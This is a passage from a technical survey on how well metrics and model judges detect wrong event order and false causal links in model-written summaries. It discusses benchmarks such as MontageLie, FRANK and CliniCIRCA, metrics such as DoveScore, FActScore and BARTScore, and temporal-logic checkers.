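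Chunking gave GPT-5.2-chat about two more correct verdicts per hundred summaries at 64,000 tokens and one more at 100,000. DeepSeek-v3 dropped to chance level. At 100,000 tokens, it caught 92% of the flawed summaries but passed only 8% of the correct ones. As with the strict rule for atomic facts, each extra verdict could wrongly reject a correct text. Larger chunks helped DeepSeek-v3 because they required fewer verdicts. For GPT-5.2-chat, the best chunk size was about 75 characters at 64,000 tokens and 100 at 100,000.

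These scores cover errors of all types, and the design looks unsuited to errors of order. As the program moves through the summary, it can match each piece only to the same part of the novel as the previous piece or to a later part. If a summary mentions an early event too late, the first check may fail because the relevant chapter lies too far back. The second check then compares the same short piece with the whole novel, where the event does occur, so the piece passes. A judge that reads the whole summary at once can at least compare the two events.

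### Reversed links in InFi-Check

*Discourse link error* is the annotation category for a wrong temporal, causal or logical connection between statements. In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) planted errors of this type in summaries of BBC news reports and Wikipedia articles. They had a language model reverse the direction of the connection between two events without changing the events themselves. In one example, a Hollywood labour dispute ends, and Disney then announces delays to its films. In the altered version, the dispute ends after Disney's announcement.

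Of the 519 summaries in the test set, only 30 contain a reversed link, 252 have no error, and the rest contain errors of five other types. For each sentence, the model under test must quote the relevant evidence and name the type of any error. o3 named the right type for none of the 30 reversed links, GPT-4o for 3%, GPT-5 for 17%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.2 for 27%. The same models were much better at *predicate errors*, in which the summary has the wrong verb or relation (80% for GPT-4o and 64% for GPT-5). These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

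The low figures overstate how much the models missed, because detecting an error but giving it the wrong label counts as a failure. Bai and colleagues also published the labels that some models chose after seeing one worked example. GPT-4o called 18 of the 30 summaries error-free and put the other 12 in wrong categories. Among 28 usable answers from o3, 11 reported no error. Another 11 reported a *circumstance error*, which is a reasonable label for an event at the wrong point in a sequence, since the category includes wrong dates. If we count any reported error as a success, GPT-4o detected 40% of the reversed links and o3 about 60%, which is still poor for short texts with the source supplied.

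Bai and colleagues then trained two open models, each with about 8 billion parameters, on 15,660 examples produced by the same process. They correctly identified 87% and 89% of the reversed links, so a small model can learn the task, though the test closely resembled the training material. For a second test set, Bai and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 instead of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to plant the errors. The trained models still identified 80% and 77% of the reversed links, so they had learned more than the style of two particular models. However, both test sets used the same method for making the errors.

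### Why splitting wins in another experiment

Whole-text judges beat FActScore, a split-and-verify metric, on MontageLie, but split-and-verify metrics did better in an experiment that corrupted text differently. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) corrupted correct answers step by step and found that these metrics tracked the corruption better than model judges did. The experiments first appeared at a workshop in 2025.

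The researchers took 100 questions that people had typed into Google, with reference answers of 250 to 700 characters, mostly from Wikipedia. A language model paraphrased each answer, and a program marked the phrases that carry facts. The model then ranked these phrases by importance and replaced most of them, in four rounds, with plausible but wrong alternatives. Including the unaltered paraphrase, each answer has five versions. In an answer about American independence, the first round moves the adoption of the Declaration from July 4 to August 5, 1776. The second changes the year to 1781, and by the fourth the answer describes the colonies as no longer under "Spanish rule".

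A good metric should give lower scores as the damage increases. Gharsallah and colleagues measured this with a correlation that equals −1 if the score falls in a straight line from the first version to the fifth. The split-and-verify metric from RAGAS, a widely used evaluation toolkit, splits both the answer and the reference into claims and compares the two sets. It reached −0.87 with GPT-4o mini. Six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, used as judges, scored between −0.62 and −0.74. Llama 3.3 70B, the only model used in both roles, also came closer to −1 when it split the text for a small entailment model to check (−0.83) than when it acted as a judge (−0.74).

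The type of damage explains most of the difference from MontageLie. A wrong date makes an atomic fact false, and each round of corruption makes more facts false, so the average of separate verdicts measures almost exactly what the experimenters varied. The RAGAS score fell from 1 to about 0.2, which matches the roughly one-fifth of marked phrases that the corruption process leaves untouched. In MontageLie every fact stays true, so such an average cannot detect the errors. The corruption process also tends to leave links intact, because the model is instructed to rank general connectors low and the lowest-ranked phrases stay unchanged.

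The two experiments also measure different abilities. AUC-ROC depends only on whether correct texts score above wrong ones, whereas the correlation depends on how closely scores track the amount of damage. A judge that gave 5 to every undamaged answer and 1 to all four damaged versions would detect every corrupted answer and have an AUC-ROC of 100%. Its correlation with the five levels of damage would be only −0.71, about the same as the better judges in the experiment. A correlation in this range could therefore come from a judge that detects errors well but grades them coarsely. That explanation does not fit every judge, since Gharsallah and colleagues report that Prometheus often marked down correct answers.

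The results don't conflict, because the better method in each experiment depended on the kind of errors the experimenters introduced. Splitting works well for counting wrong names, dates and numbers, but a system that must get the sequence of events right also needs a separate check of their order.

### From planted errors to natural ones

When experimenters plant an error, they know what changed and can keep the rest of the text almost the same. If a metric can't distinguish a summary from a shuffled copy, it will also miss the same shuffle when a model produces it by accident.

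Planted errors do not show how often models make such errors, because the experimenter decides how many to plant. *LongNovel* balances its error types and makes half of its summaries flawed. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-5.2-chat passed 82% of the correct summaries and caught 80% of the flawed ones. With half of the summaries flawed, about 82% of its alarms are justified. If only 5% were flawed, 19% of the same judge's alarms would be justified. Finding the real proportion requires people to annotate ordinary model outputs.

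Natural errors may also be smaller than planted ones. If a model swaps two neighbouring events in a ten-event summary, it inverts one of the 45 pairs of events, which gives a shuffle degree of about 0.02. This is below the range of MontageLie's extreme lies, on which GPT-4o mini scored only 58.57%. Some natural errors will be easier to find, though, such as a misplaced event that also has a wrong date.

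Who writes the errors may also matter. Gharsallah and colleagues note that an earlier benchmark, BUMP, used human-written errors because model-written ones turned out to be systematically different. In their own blind comparison of model-written and expert-written corruptions, evaluators had no clear preference in 85% of cases. But the two evaluators' choices on the corrupted answers agreed only slightly more than chance (a kappa of 0.113), so this is weak evidence that the two kinds are interchangeable. Errors that an expert writes on purpose may also differ from those a model makes while trying to be accurate.

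*LongNovel* fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on ordinary model-written summaries, and the model scored 0.577 at 16,000 tokens. It scored 0.773 when planted errors were added to the training data. Some of that gain may come from practice with the test's format, since the test set also contains planted errors.

Bai and colleagues compared planted and natural errors more directly. They ran their trained checkers on FRANK, a collection of model-written news summaries in which people had labelled the errors. The checkers had named 87% and 89% of the planted link errors, but they named only 14.5% and 16.7% of the link errors in FRANK. Part of the drop comes from the way of counting, because a summary in FRANK often has several errors and the checkers tend to name just one. Their accuracy also fell for other types of error, such as predicate errors, from 95% and 94% to 28% and 42%. GPT-4o, o3 and DeepSeek-V3.2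 named even fewer of the link errors in FRANK, between 0% and 7.4%, so the training carried over to natural errors, but only weakly.

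## What annotators find in real model outputs

Human labels on ordinary outputs show how often a model gets the order or cause of events wrong on its own, and how many of those errors a metric detects. An error count from an automatic judge alone can't separate the two, because it omits the errors the judge missed and includes its false alarms.

### FRANK and the discourse link error

FRANK, the collection in which Bai and colleagues' checkers found so few link errors, contains 2,250 machine-written summaries of news articles (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021, *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*). Five systems summarised 250 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and four summarised 250 from the XSum collection. Three paid annotators read each of the 4,942 sentences in the context of its summary and chose a category for any error.

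| Category | What is wrong | Share of flawed summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Entity error | the main person or thing, or one of its attributes | 36% |
| Out-of-article error | the article does not contain the information | 27% |
| Circumstance error | the time, place or manner | 13% |
| Grammatical error | the sentence is too garbled to check | 12% |
| Predicate error | the verb or relation | 10% |
| Coreference error | a pronoun refers to the wrong thing or to nothing | 10% |
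| Discourse link error | the connection between statements | 3% |

A summary can contain several errors, so the shares add up to more than 100%. In FRANK's example of a discourse link error, the article says that scientists had to sequence the DNA of Ebola, identify possible vaccines and then show successful trials. The summary puts the trials before the sequencing.

The annotators found at least one error in 60% of the summaries, so about 2% of all summaries contained a link error. The rate is low partly because the summaries are short. An XSum summary is a single sentence, so it has no links between sentences to get wrong, and the CNN and Daily Mail summaries average three sentences. One system, which often copied whole sentences from the CNN and Daily Mail articles, made no link errors on them.

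The annotators may also have missed some link errors. A sentence counted as wrong only if at least two of its three annotators marked it wrong, and even when all three did, they agreed only moderately on the category (a kappa of 0.39). Annotators who disagreed with a link-error label sometimes chose a predicate or entity error instead, though there were too few cases to conclude much from this.

The systems are long obsolete. Two pretrained models among them, BERTSum and BART, made fewer errors than most of the older systems, but Pagnoni and colleagues report that discourse errors made up a larger share of the two models' errors. Most of these discourse errors were wrong pronouns. Of BART's flawed summaries, 33% had a coreference error and only 4% had a link error.

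### Correlation by error type

Pagnoni and colleagues also used the labels to test metrics. They correlated each metric's score for a summary with the share of its sentences that people judged factual, controlling for the system and the dataset. Without these controls, a metric could correlate well just by giving low scores to anything that looked like an XSum summary, since 92% of those were flawed, compared with 43% of the others.

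They then left out the errors of one category $c$ and calculated the correlation $\rho$ again:

$$\Delta_c=\rho_{\text{all}}-\rho_{\text{without }c}$$

If the correlation falls when errors of one kind are removed, $\Delta_c$ is positive, and the metric was responding to those errors. A value near zero means the errors contributed little or nothing to the correlation, and a negative value means they reduced it.

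No metric correlated strongly with the human labels. FactCC, which checks each sentence against the article and averages the verdicts, had a correlation of 0.20 and a $\Delta$ close to zero for discourse errors. FEQA and QAGS, which generate questions from the summary and compare the answers found in the summary and the article, had negative $\Delta$ values for these errors. DAE did best on discourse errors, although it checks grammatical relations between words, which are smaller units than FactCC's sentences. Unit size alone therefore does not determine how well a metric detects discourse errors.

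However, this analysis combined coreference and link errors. Coreference errors were about three times as common, so the results may mostly reflect how well the metrics handle pronouns.

A metric can miss every error in a rare category and still correlate strongly with human verdicts. Suppose that annotators find errors in 600 of 1,000 summaries, and that 18 of the 600 contain only link errors. A metric that catches every other kind of error but no link errors classifies 982 summaries correctly, and its correlation with the human verdicts is 0.96. If 180 of the 600 contained only link errors, the correlation would be 0.69, even though the metric misses every link error in both cases.

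The breakdown by category has a similar weakness. In the first case, leaving out the 18 summaries raises the correlation from 0.96 to 1, so $\Delta$ is only −0.04. A value that small could easily be mistaken for noise, particularly with real metrics whose overall correlations are 0.2 or 0.3.

### Longer summaries

Longer texts have more places where link errors can occur. Koh, Ju and colleagues (2022) had three annotators apply FRANK's categories to 408 summaries of scientific papers and government reports in *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?* Versions of BART and PEGASUS generated the summaries, which were 5 to 15 sentences long. The sources averaged more than 6,000 tokens.

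The annotators found errors in 35% of the summaries of papers and 81% of the summaries of government reports. Link errors were more common in the summaries of papers, which Koh and colleagues attribute to heavier paraphrasing. Link errors were also more common when a model received selected important sentences instead of continuous text. Both findings make sense, because a model that rewrites a passage or works from selected sentences has to supply links that copying would have preserved.

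The researchers then repeated the leave-one-type-out analysis, this time with link errors as a separate category. FactCC and SummaC, which work sentence by sentence, and QUAL, which works question by question, did not correlate well with link errors. BARTScore and OpenIE correlated better.

BARTScore is the average log-probability that a summarisation model assigns to the words of the summary. For a summary $y$ of $m$ tokens and a source text $d$,

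$$\text{BARTScore}(y,d)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},d)$$

The probability of each token $y_t$ depends on all the tokens before it, $y_{<t}$, so moving a sentence can change the score. In Output A of the pump example, the model would have to predict "The pump then failed" after text in which the operator had already closed the valve.

This difference does not show in the overall correlations. On the scientific papers, SummaC and the version of BARTScore trained on similar documents both reached 0.32, although one responds to link errors far better than the other. BARTScore has its own weakness in detecting entity errors, and averaging the two metrics raised the correlation to 0.38.

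Koh and colleagues attribute BARTScore's result to its use of the whole summary as context, which is consistent with its formula. Their explanation for OpenIE, that it assesses relations between statements, is less convincing. OpenIE extracts triples of subject, relation and object and matches them with the source, and a single triple may not show which event came first. BARTScore's success is also partly circular, because BART generated half of the summaries. A low probability may show where BART had low confidence in its own output, and would be weaker evidence of a false link that another model generated with high confidence.

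### The case for ignoring rare errors

If link errors are so uncommon, a developer might reasonably work on something else. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *FRSUM*, trained summarisation models to resist only wrong names and numbers, because these were the most common errors in existing systems. By FRANK's figures, entity errors affect about twelve times as many flawed summaries as link errors do, so halving entity errors would help far more readers than eliminating link errors.

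The rate of causal and temporal errors in three-sentence news summaries may not hold for everything a model writes. A summary with 3 sentences has 3 pairs of sentences that could be in the wrong order, and one with 15 has 105. Most of those pairs have no important link, but the opportunities for error still grow faster than the text. How often an error occurs also doesn't show how much harm it does. In an accident report, a misspelt name is usually easier to correct than a wrong cause.

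Long narratives would be a good test, but the natural rate of causal and temporal errors in them is still uncertain. *LongNovel* uses a deliberately chosen mix of errors, so it cannot show how often they occur naturally. Timelines offer better evidence because every entry includes a claim about time.

### Patient timelines in CliniCIRCA

Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues (2026), in *CliniCIRCA*, built a system that turns a hospital discharge summary into a dated history of the patient. They tested it on 52 summaries, averaging 1,774 words, from patients with at least one psychiatric diagnosis. The system, which runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro, works in three stages:

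1. The model lists every clinical event in the discharge summary as a short statement.
2. It gives each event a time label: an exact date, an approximate date, "before admission" or "indeterminate".
3. It writes a shorter chronological summary from the dated list, after people have corrected the list.

Reviewers guided by two psychiatric clinicians checked all 15,891 events from the first two stages and found 629 errors, 608 of them temporal. Only 3.8% of the events had a temporal error, but 50 of the 52 timelines contained at least one, with an average of about 12 per timeline. A metric that checked the events' wording but not their dates would have scored this collection at about 99.9%.

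An error can be rare per fact and still affect nearly every document. Temporal errors made up 97% of all errors, but that share does not carry over to ordinary summaries. The first stage stays close to the source's wording, which prevents many other mistakes, and the second stage consists entirely of decisions about time.

The errors also differ from the swapped events in MontageLie. They are wrong dates and wrong levels of precision, and some are nearly harmless. In 24 cases, the model attached an admission date to a fact about the patient, such as age or sex, when the fact belonged under "before admission". In another 151, it did the same to medication the patient was already taking, which could lead a doctor to conclude that the hospital had started the drug. Zhang and colleagues similarly warn that a wrong time is riskier for medication or self-harm than for a laboratory value.

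### Errors by the writer and errors by the judge

Zhang and colleagues also had Gemini 3.1 Pro judge the dated events. It reported 602 temporal errors, while human reviewers found 608. The totals are close only because different mistakes cancel out, as they did in the averages that Min and colleagues published for FActScore. The judge missed 169 of the 175 false dates on medication and patient facts. It also reported 200 errors that the reviewers had not marked, many of them disputes over whether a range of dates was wrong or merely too broad.

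On the third-stage summaries, the judge erred in the other direction, reporting too many errors. It scored the summaries 99.93% for faithfulness and 95.33% for temporal accuracy, but when people reviewed the 262 errors behind these scores, they upheld only 39. Even if all 39 were temporal, temporal accuracy would be about 99.4%. Most of the gap between the two scores, the kind that fact-by-fact scoring would hide, therefore seems to come from the judge's mistakes. The 99.4% could be somewhat too high, because the reviewers counted only errors that the judge had listed.

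The judge was more useful for finding which summaries needed attention. It flagged 18 of the 52 summaries, and a person confirmed at least one error in 13 of those. One summary accounted for 100 of the flagged errors, but only 5 of them were real, so the raw count is a poor measure of how bad a summary is.

Other checkers have trouble with time when the wording only implies it. In *Standardizing Longitudinal Radiology Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation* (2026), a language model labelled sentences in radiology reports that contain information about change over time. Reviewers checked 1,975 sentences and classed 30 of the labels as true errors. The model made 28 of these errors by overlooking implicit time words such as "old", but it never missed an explicit comparison with an earlier examination. The model was reading reports, so its errors do not show that a model writing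 a report would get the order wrong.

Published error rates for news timelines are harder to use because they combine many kinds of error. In *NTS-CoT*, Lyu, Yan and colleagues (2026) had volunteers check model-written summaries of 1,500 news articles and 300 summaries of the events on a date. They found unfaithful content in 28.6% of the article summaries and omissions in 23.7% of the date summaries, but did not report errors of order or cause separately.

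Some of the omissions are missing causes. In one example, a timeline says that a man named Saleh arrived in the United States but leaves out that he came for medical treatment. A measure of precision alone would give this entry a perfect score. Lyu and colleagues address the problem by having the model list causal links between reports and add them to the timeline. In their tests, human evaluators preferred the resulting summaries for completeness in 54% of comparisons with an earlier method. The model could also invent a cause in this added step, and the automatic scores they report would not reveal it because they measure only word overlap and correct dates.

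### Causal claims that go beyond the evidence

A model can also state a correlation as a cause, as in the pump example's claim that hot weather makes pumps fail. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) tested how much this error depends on the request. Each of the six scenarios gives a statistic about companies that adopted AI and leaves room for an explanation other than AI. In one, report-writing time fell by 40% after adoption, but the company had improved its workflow at the same time.

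Four models from 2026 received each scenario in two forms. An academic prompt asked them to examine the data from the perspective of causal relationships, and a practical prompt asked for business advice. A response counted as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as another possible cause or the lack of a control group.

| Model | Cautious, academic prompt | Cautious, practical prompt |
|---|---|---|
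| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% |

Nearly all the cautious replies to practical prompts came from one scenario, in which the user asked how to judge the evidence. In the other five scenarios, the user wanted a recommendation or help justifying one, and only 1 of 200 responses was cautious. Okumura then prompted the models to reconsider from the perspective of causal relationships. Depending on the model, 71% to 100% of the responses that had lacked caution became cautious, so the models could evidently identify the problem but had not mentioned it at first.

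The contrast is larger than it would be in everyday use, because the academic prompt and the follow-up both mention causal relationships. A neutral request for a summary might produce results somewhere in between. A response without a specific warning also doesn't always make a causal error. Some contained a vague reservation, and a response can recommend trying a tool without claiming that the tool caused the savings. Claude Opus 4.7 scored all the responses, including its own. Okumura checked 50 of the scores by hand and agreed with 90% of them, but all 50 were for Opus's replies to practical prompts.

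Summaries of research provide similar but less direct evidence. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared model-written summaries of 100 medical articles with human-written summaries of the same articles in a medical journal. The odds that a summary contained a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the model-written summaries. Such a conclusion may apply a result to too many patients without misstating any cause, and the models tested, such as GPT-4 Turbo and ChatGPT-4o, are now old.

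Sometimes the overclaim is already in the source. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) used a classifier to check the conclusions of 81,132 observational studies, in which nobody assigns the treatment, and found causal claims in 31.0%. The design of the study may justify some of those claims. If a model repeats an unjustified one, its summary is still faithful to the paper, so a metric that compares the two should pass it. Catching the error requires evidence from outside the paper.

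This kind of error is also hard for automated checkers to detect. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) covers models built to detect exaggeration by comparing press releases with the abstracts of the studies they describe. The models did best when both texts claimed only a correlation and worst on direct causal claims, especially when one text stated a cause directly and the other stated it in a weaker form.

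### Right causes and supported facts in CommonWhy

If causal correctness and fact-by-fact scores are separate, some answers should have true facts and a wrong cause. *CommonWhy* (Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner, 2026) comes close to testing this because it measures both. It contains 15,000 "why" questions about people, places and events in Wikidata, an online database of facts. One question is why An Chang-ok could not have voted for Choi Kyu-hah to become president of South Korea. Acceptable answers include that An was born in 2003, after Choi took office in 1979, and that Choi did not win office in a public election.

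GPT-4o judged whether each response was logically equivalent to an accepted answer. On questions about little-known subjects, o3 was right 67.9% of the time, GPT-5.1 57.1% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 43.8%. Some responses marked wrong may have given a valid reason, because the accepted answers include only causes that two annotators both identified.

Similarity to the accepted answers was a poor guide to correctness. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest on BERTScore, which compares meaning, and ROUGE-L, which compares wording, but it was right far less often than o3. This finding may not apply to metrics that check facts one by one, because they don't measure similarity.

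For that comparison, Toroghi and colleagues calculated FActScore only for the responses that GPT-4o judged correct. The scores were modest, and lower for little-known subjects, so a response can give the right cause along with unsupported facts. Similarly, *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models endorsed medical hypotheses, but only 11% to 58% of the papers they cited in support were valid.

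Neither result shows a wrong cause surrounded by supported facts, the combination that matters most here. A response to the question about An could consist entirely of the true statement that Choi became president in 1979 and get a FActScore of 100% without explaining anything. Calculating FActScore for the roughly one-third of o3's responses that GPT-4o marked wrong would show how often this happens.

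## Checking the order of events

A metric can detect when an account puts events in the wrong order if it scores their order as well as the events themselves. DoveScore, from Zheng and colleagues, does this by adding an order score to the usual fact-by-fact check.

### How DoveScore works

DoveScore has four steps, and a language model carries out the first three:

1. A *decomposer* splits the output into two lists. Event facts describe actions, changes or states of mind that belong to a point in time, such as "Dr. Lin submitted her resignation". Descriptive facts hold regardless of time, such as "Octopuses have three hearts".
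2. A *fact checker* compares each fact with the source text and answers true or false. The event score $S_E$ is the share of event facts that pass, and the descriptive score $S_D$ is the share of descriptive facts that pass.
3. A *sorter* takes the event facts that passed and puts them in order twice, once according to the source text and once according to the output. The order score $S_{EO}$ is 1 minus the shuffle degree between the two sequences, so it is 1 if they agree and 0 if one is the exact reverse of the other.
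4. A formula combines the three scores:

$$\text{DoveScore}=\alpha\,S_E\,S_{EO}+(1-\alpha)\,S_D$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of all facts that are event facts. The sorting excludes descriptive facts, such as the size of a tank, because they have no place on a timeline and a summary can mention them anywhere.

The order score is a rescaled version of an older measure. *Kendall's tau* compares two orderings of the same $n$ items by counting the pairs $I$ whose relative order differs. *Neural Sentence Ordering Based on Constraint Graphs* (2021) describes it as one of the most frequent choices for judging the coherence of a text automatically:

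$$\tau=1-\frac{2I}{n(n-1)/2},\qquad S_{EO}=\frac{1+\tau}{2}$$

Output A from the pump example has three event facts and one descriptive fact, the size of the tank. All four are true, and the shuffle degree is 1/3, so the score is

$$0.75\times1\times\tfrac{2}{3}+0.25\times1=0.75$$

Output B has its events in the right order, so its order score is 1 whatever it claims about the cause:

| Output | Event score | Order score | Descriptive score | DoveScore | FActScore |
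|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong order) | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| B (wrong cause), if the decomposer drops the causal claim | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B (wrong cause), if the decomposer keeps it and the checker rejects it | 3/4 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

DoveScore gives Output B the same score as FActScore in both cases, so an order check cannot replace a causal check.

### Results on MontageLie

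Zheng and colleagues used GPT-4o mini for all three model steps, which allows a comparison with the same model as a whole-text judge. The figures are AUC-ROC in percent:

| Metric | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoveScore | 69.06 | 68.27 | 65.80 | 57.87 | 65.25 |
| GPT-4o mini as whole-text judge | 68.77 | 66.39 | 63.17 | 58.57 | 64.23 |

FActScore averaged 50.45 with the same model, 14.8 points below DoveScore. DoveScore's average lead over the whole-text judge is only about one point, and the judge did slightly better on the subtlest shuffles. Zheng and colleagues give no confidence intervals. With 1,303 source texts, each AUC-ROC has a standard error of roughly one point, so DoveScore's lead over the judge could be due to chance.

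The comparison also favoured DoveScore because its sorter had explicit instructions about order and the judge did not. On this evidence, the main reason to prefer DoveScore is that its two sorted lists show which events have changed places.

### Why one decisive swap barely moves the score

The more events a summary has, the smaller the share of event pairs that one swap inverts. With 30 events there are 435 pairs, so swapping two neighbours lowers the order score only from 1 to 0.998. Swapping two events $d$ places apart inverts $2d-1$ pairs, so a swap across five places lowers the score by only about 0.02.

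If the decomposer, checker and sorter were flawless, every correct summary would score 1 and every shuffled one slightly less, so AUC-ROC would be perfect despite the small difference. Real components make mistakes, though, and one mistake can change a score more than the swap does. If the checker wrongly rejects one of $n$ true events, the event score falls by $1/n$, which is as much as the order score would fall after $(n-1)/2$ swaps of neighbouring events. With 30 events, that is 14.5 swaps.

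A single swap can still change the meaning of a whole story, as in the story of Amy and Mike, where one misplaced event shifts the blame. *LongNovel* created its temporal errors by prompting a model to choose two key events in a summary and swap them. DoveScore gives every pair of events equal weight, so it counts a swap of two unrelated scenes the same as a swap of two key events. A metric could instead count only the pairs that the source text connects, but it would need to identify those pairs.

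Readers may not weigh all pairs equally either. In *Evaluating Text Coherence at Sentence and Paragraph Levels* (2020), six people rated the coherence of 80 passages with rearranged sentences. Their ratings matched Kendall's tau less well than they matched WLCS-l, a measure that becomes stricter as texts get longer. But a coherent text can still be inaccurate, and most of the lies in MontageLie read smoothly.

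### Telling order and event order

A text has two orders: the order in which it mentions events, and the order in which it says they happened. They differ in a flashback, as in this accurate summary of the pump note:

> The 5,000-litre tank overflowed. The pump had failed earlier, and the operator had then closed a valve.

The summary mentions the overflow first, then the pump failure, then the valve closure. It still says the events happened in the same order as in the note, with the pump failure first, the valve closure second and the overflow last. A metric that compared the order of mention with the note would count two of the three pairs as inverted and give the summary a DoveScore of 0.5, lower than Output A's.

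The prompts show that DoveScore uses event order. The sorter must give the "correct chronological order of events", and one of the two worked examples in its prompt contains a flashback. Sarah goes out for lunch and calls a friend, and the text then mentions that she had answered a message earlier that morning after checking her email. The answer provided for this example begins with the email. The decomposer's prompt also requires the event facts to be in chronological order.

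This is the right choice, but it makes sorting harder. In most MontageLie lies, the sorter has to infer the false order from the sequence of sentences. A model doing the sorting might instead put the events in the order that seems most plausible, with the violence before the break-up. The sorted lie would then match the source text and get a perfect score.

Recent models still have trouble with flashbacks. Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote and annotated 360 stories with between 8 and 78 events each. They gave five models each story with a list of its events and asked how every pair of events was related in time. Of the before-and-after pairs it answered, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash got 91% to 92% right when the story, the list or both put the earlier event first. When both put the later event first, its accuracy fell to 74%,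 and GPT-6-Luna's was 71%. When the list put the later event first, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite got only 38% or 23% right, depending on the order in the story.

The order of the list could also affect DoveScore. The decomposer lists events in the order they appear in the output. If the sorter receives them in that order and relies on their position, it may return the same order for the source text, which would make the order score too high. Shuffling the list before sorting would remove this cue.

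Some kinds of writing describe events in nearly the order they happened, so the difference between the two orders has little effect. Eirew, Avisar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Retrieval Ranking Models Capture Event Order?*, searched 6,079 disaster reports for those matching a given sequence of events. Their method matches each event in the query to a sentence and requires the matched sentences to follow the query's order. They scored the results by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the first result is always relevant and 0.5 if the first relevant result is always second. With the better of two matching models, the method scored 0.70, compared with 0.55 when the matches could come in any order.

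The 0.70 result was obtained after a language model rearranged each report's sentences into event order. The original order gave 0.67, which was not statistically different from 0.70, and a random order gave 0.50. Disaster reports evidently describe events roughly in the order they happened, so a summary of a novel with many flashbacks would be a harder test.

Eirew and colleagues also count a report as inconsistent only if it clearly contradicts the required order, and they accept simultaneous events and unclear cases. DoveScore's sorter, by contrast, has to return a single sequence even if the source text leaves the order open. According to the pump note, the pump failed before the other two events, but only the order of the sentences suggests that the valve closed before the tank overflowed. If a summary reversed those two events, DoveScore would probably lower the summary's score, even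 though their order is not explicit in the note.

### Checks based on temporal logic

When the events have dates, a program, rather than a model, can sort them. *ChronoFact* (2024) describes a system that extracts events from a claim and the evidence, arranges them on a timeline, and checks both the individual events and their order. Other systems translate statements about time into a formal language, so that a program can derive the right answer by fixed rules.

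Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM Fact-conflicting Hallucinations Enhanced by Temporal-logic-based Reasoning*, use *metric temporal logic*, which adds time limits to words such as "eventually" and "until". Their tool, Drowzee, takes dated facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata, combines them into questions, and works out the answers in the programming language Prolog. One operator, $F_{[a,b]}$, means "at some point between $a$ and $b$ years from now". For a record of dated facts $H$, a year $t$ and a statement $\varphi$,

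$$(H,t)\models F_{[a,b]}\,\varphi\iff\text{there is a } d\in[a,b]\text{ with }(H,t+d)\models\varphi$$

The symbol $\models$ means that the statement on the right is true for the record and year on the left. One question is whether the television series *Ben 10* aired between one and three years after 2000. The series ran from 2005 to 2008, so the statement is true for any starting year from 2002 (2002 + 3 = 2005) to 2007 (2007 + 1 = 2008). The year 2000 is outside this range, so the answer is no. Claude 3.5 gave the correct dates for the series but still answered yes.

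Drowzee generated 1,800 such questions for nine models. Counting refusals as correct, the error rate ranged from 16.7% for GPT-4 to 39.2% for Llama 2 70B. GPT-4 made errors on 1% of questions built on "not", 27% of those on "at some point", 30% of those on "throughout" and 34% of those on "until". These models are now old. The rates also depend on an automatic comparison of each model's stated reasoning with the known facts, which may reject correct reasoning if the wording is unfamiliar.

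Drowzee tests how a model answers questions, and it needs a reliable record of dates. Many stories have no dates, and some of their events overlap, which a sorted list can't express. *Allen's interval algebra* can describe overlapping events and doesn't need dates. It treats each event as a stretch of time with a start and an end, and defines 13 relations between two events, including "before", "during" and "overlaps".

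A program can check whether a set of these relations is consistent without knowing what really happened. If an output places the pump failure before the valve closure, it must also place the valve closure after the pump failure. There must also be some choice of start and end times that makes all the relations true. The program therefore looks for loops that no timeline can satisfy, such as the failure coming before the closure, the closure before an alarm, and the alarm before the failure.

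Output A would pass this check, because a valve can close before a pump fails. In tests by Sakhawat and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gave contradictory answers for only 0.3% of the pairs that it answered in both directions, but 24.7% of its answers disagreed with the annotations. When a solver made the models' answers consistent with as few changes as possible, accuracy on the answered pairs changed by at most 2.5 percentage points. The check did reveal annotation errors that made 32 of the 360 annotated timelines impossible.

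Logic is more useful when the true relations between events are already known. *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs* (2026) generates puzzles from a set of relations, and a solver works out which relations remain possible between any two events. The framework accepts a step in a model's reasoning only if the step lists exactly those possibilities, but the model can take any route to the answer.

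For an ordinary source text, a person or program must first extract the relations, and most errors seem to arise at this step. When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made errors on events mentioned at least two sentences apart, it could have derived the right relation from two of its own correct answers in only 4.4% of cases. In nearly all the others, it had not obtained the necessary relations from the story, so better logic afterwards would not have helped.

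### How accurately models sort events

DoveScore depends on a model that can sort events, and Zheng and colleagues say the sorter is the part that most needs further research. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) tested whether models could tell if one historical event happened before another. Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Jamba 1.5 were right about half the time, no better than guessing. The study also found that models struggled to order events they could date correctly.

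Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, tested longer lists. To separate sorting from knowledge, they first asked the model for the year of each event and kept only the events it dated correctly. GPT-4.1 then sorted lists of twentieth-century events, with 20 trials for each length:

| Events in the list | Lists sorted perfectly | Average Kendall's tau |
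|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 45% | 0.88 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0% | 0.87 |
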